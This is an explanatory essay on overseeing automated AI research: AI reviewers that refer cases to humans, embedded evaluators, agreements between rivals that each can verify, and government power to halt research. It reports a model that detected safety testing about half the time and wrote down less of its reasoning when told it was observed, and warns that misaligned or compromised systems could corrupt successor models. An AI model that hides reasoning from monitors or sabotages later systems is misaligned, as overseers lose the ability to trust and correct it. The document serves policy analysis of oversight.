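Anthropic's monitors already review agents' work at machine speed and leave people only the highest-priority cases. If agents made a million decisions a day and the AI reviewer referred one in 10,000, people would get 100 cases. At an hour per case, 13 people working eight-hour days could handle them. Ten times as many decisions would require 125 people unless the AI reviewer referred a smaller share, and a company in a race would be tempted to reduce the share.

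The more serious objection is that nobody knows how far to trust the AI reviewer. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem and warn that a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) could corrupt the development of its successors. A system that was aligned at first might also do this if someone tampered with it. Research agents inside a company have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. An AI reviewer with similar access would be an equally attractive target.

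Testing the reviewer beforehand may not show whether it can be trusted either. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time when safety testers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour during a test is weak evidence if the system may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they are copies of one model and always miss the same actions. A company could use models from different developers, older models with a longer track record, or simple programs that block certain actions whatever an AI recommends. It could also have people check a random sample of the cases that the reviewers didn't refer to them,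 since any dangerous actions the reviewers missed would be among those cases.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would check whether an AI company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in a quote in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He compares them to bank supervisors, and Chan and colleagues also mention the inspectors whom America's nuclear regulator stations at power plants.

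Evaluators could confirm whether Anthropic delayed its training run. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders currently can't, because none of them saw the original schedule. Anthropic did tell prospective investors in October that it had postponed pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. An evaluator could check the internal schedules, and could also search the company's logs to see whether a new model did any forbidden research during its 14-day wait.

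Such checks could be done in days, because they mostly involve comparing records with a rule. Judging whether a new model is safe would take longer, and if development moved very fast, the evaluators would fall behind like everyone else. They might also grow too sympathetic to the people they work beside, or avoid criticism for fear of losing their access. Amodei's legislative proposal would give the government the power to block internal training and use as well as public releases.

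### Agreements that rivals can check

A slowdown between competitors will hold only if each can tell whether the others are keeping to it. Suppose two rivals agree to stay at the autumn 2026 pace, but one secretly works ten times as fast. It would gain nine days of progress on the other every day, enough to close a three-month gap in about ten days. At twice the agreed pace, closing that gap would take three months. Cheating would be slower before research was fully automated, so inspectors would have far more time to catch it. This is a strong reason to prepare an agreement early.

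Monitoring AI research is also harder than counting missiles. Inspectors could identify large data centres, but the same chips can serve customers, train a model or run thousands of automated researchers. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing, without learning the other side's commercial or military secrets. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on technology that could make such checks possible between parties that don't trust each other. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that do automated AI research, and ways to pause that research without shutting down everything else.

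Plan A relies on such checks. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the scenario, describes a system in which AI research becomes transparent and many companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Under this system, no state could safely turn a large computing cluster into a secret superintelligence project. If everyone is close to the frontier, nobody has a long lead to protect, but more organisations could cheat and inspectors have more places to watch.

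The United States and China have at least started to talk. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but neither side could use it to verify how much research the other is doing.

### Who controls the power to halt research

Most of these substitutes work better if a government can order a company to stop, but a government could misuse that power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, responded to Amodei by calling the regulator the plan's single point of failure and predicting that established companies would write the rules to keep others out. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

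Such abuse would have larger consequences if research were faster. At ten times the autumn 2026 pace, a 30-day order halting research at every other company would give the favoured company the equivalent of 300 days of progress at the autumn 2026 pace, while its competitors made none. The same power could let officials secure the most capable AI for themselves.

Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects many problems with any such process, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits. The law could apply the same published thresholds to every company, require officials to give reasons, and make each order expire unless they renewed it. Companies should also be able to appeal, but a court that normally takes two months would be too slow, because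 a favoured competitor at the tenfold pace would make 20 months of progress before the ruling.
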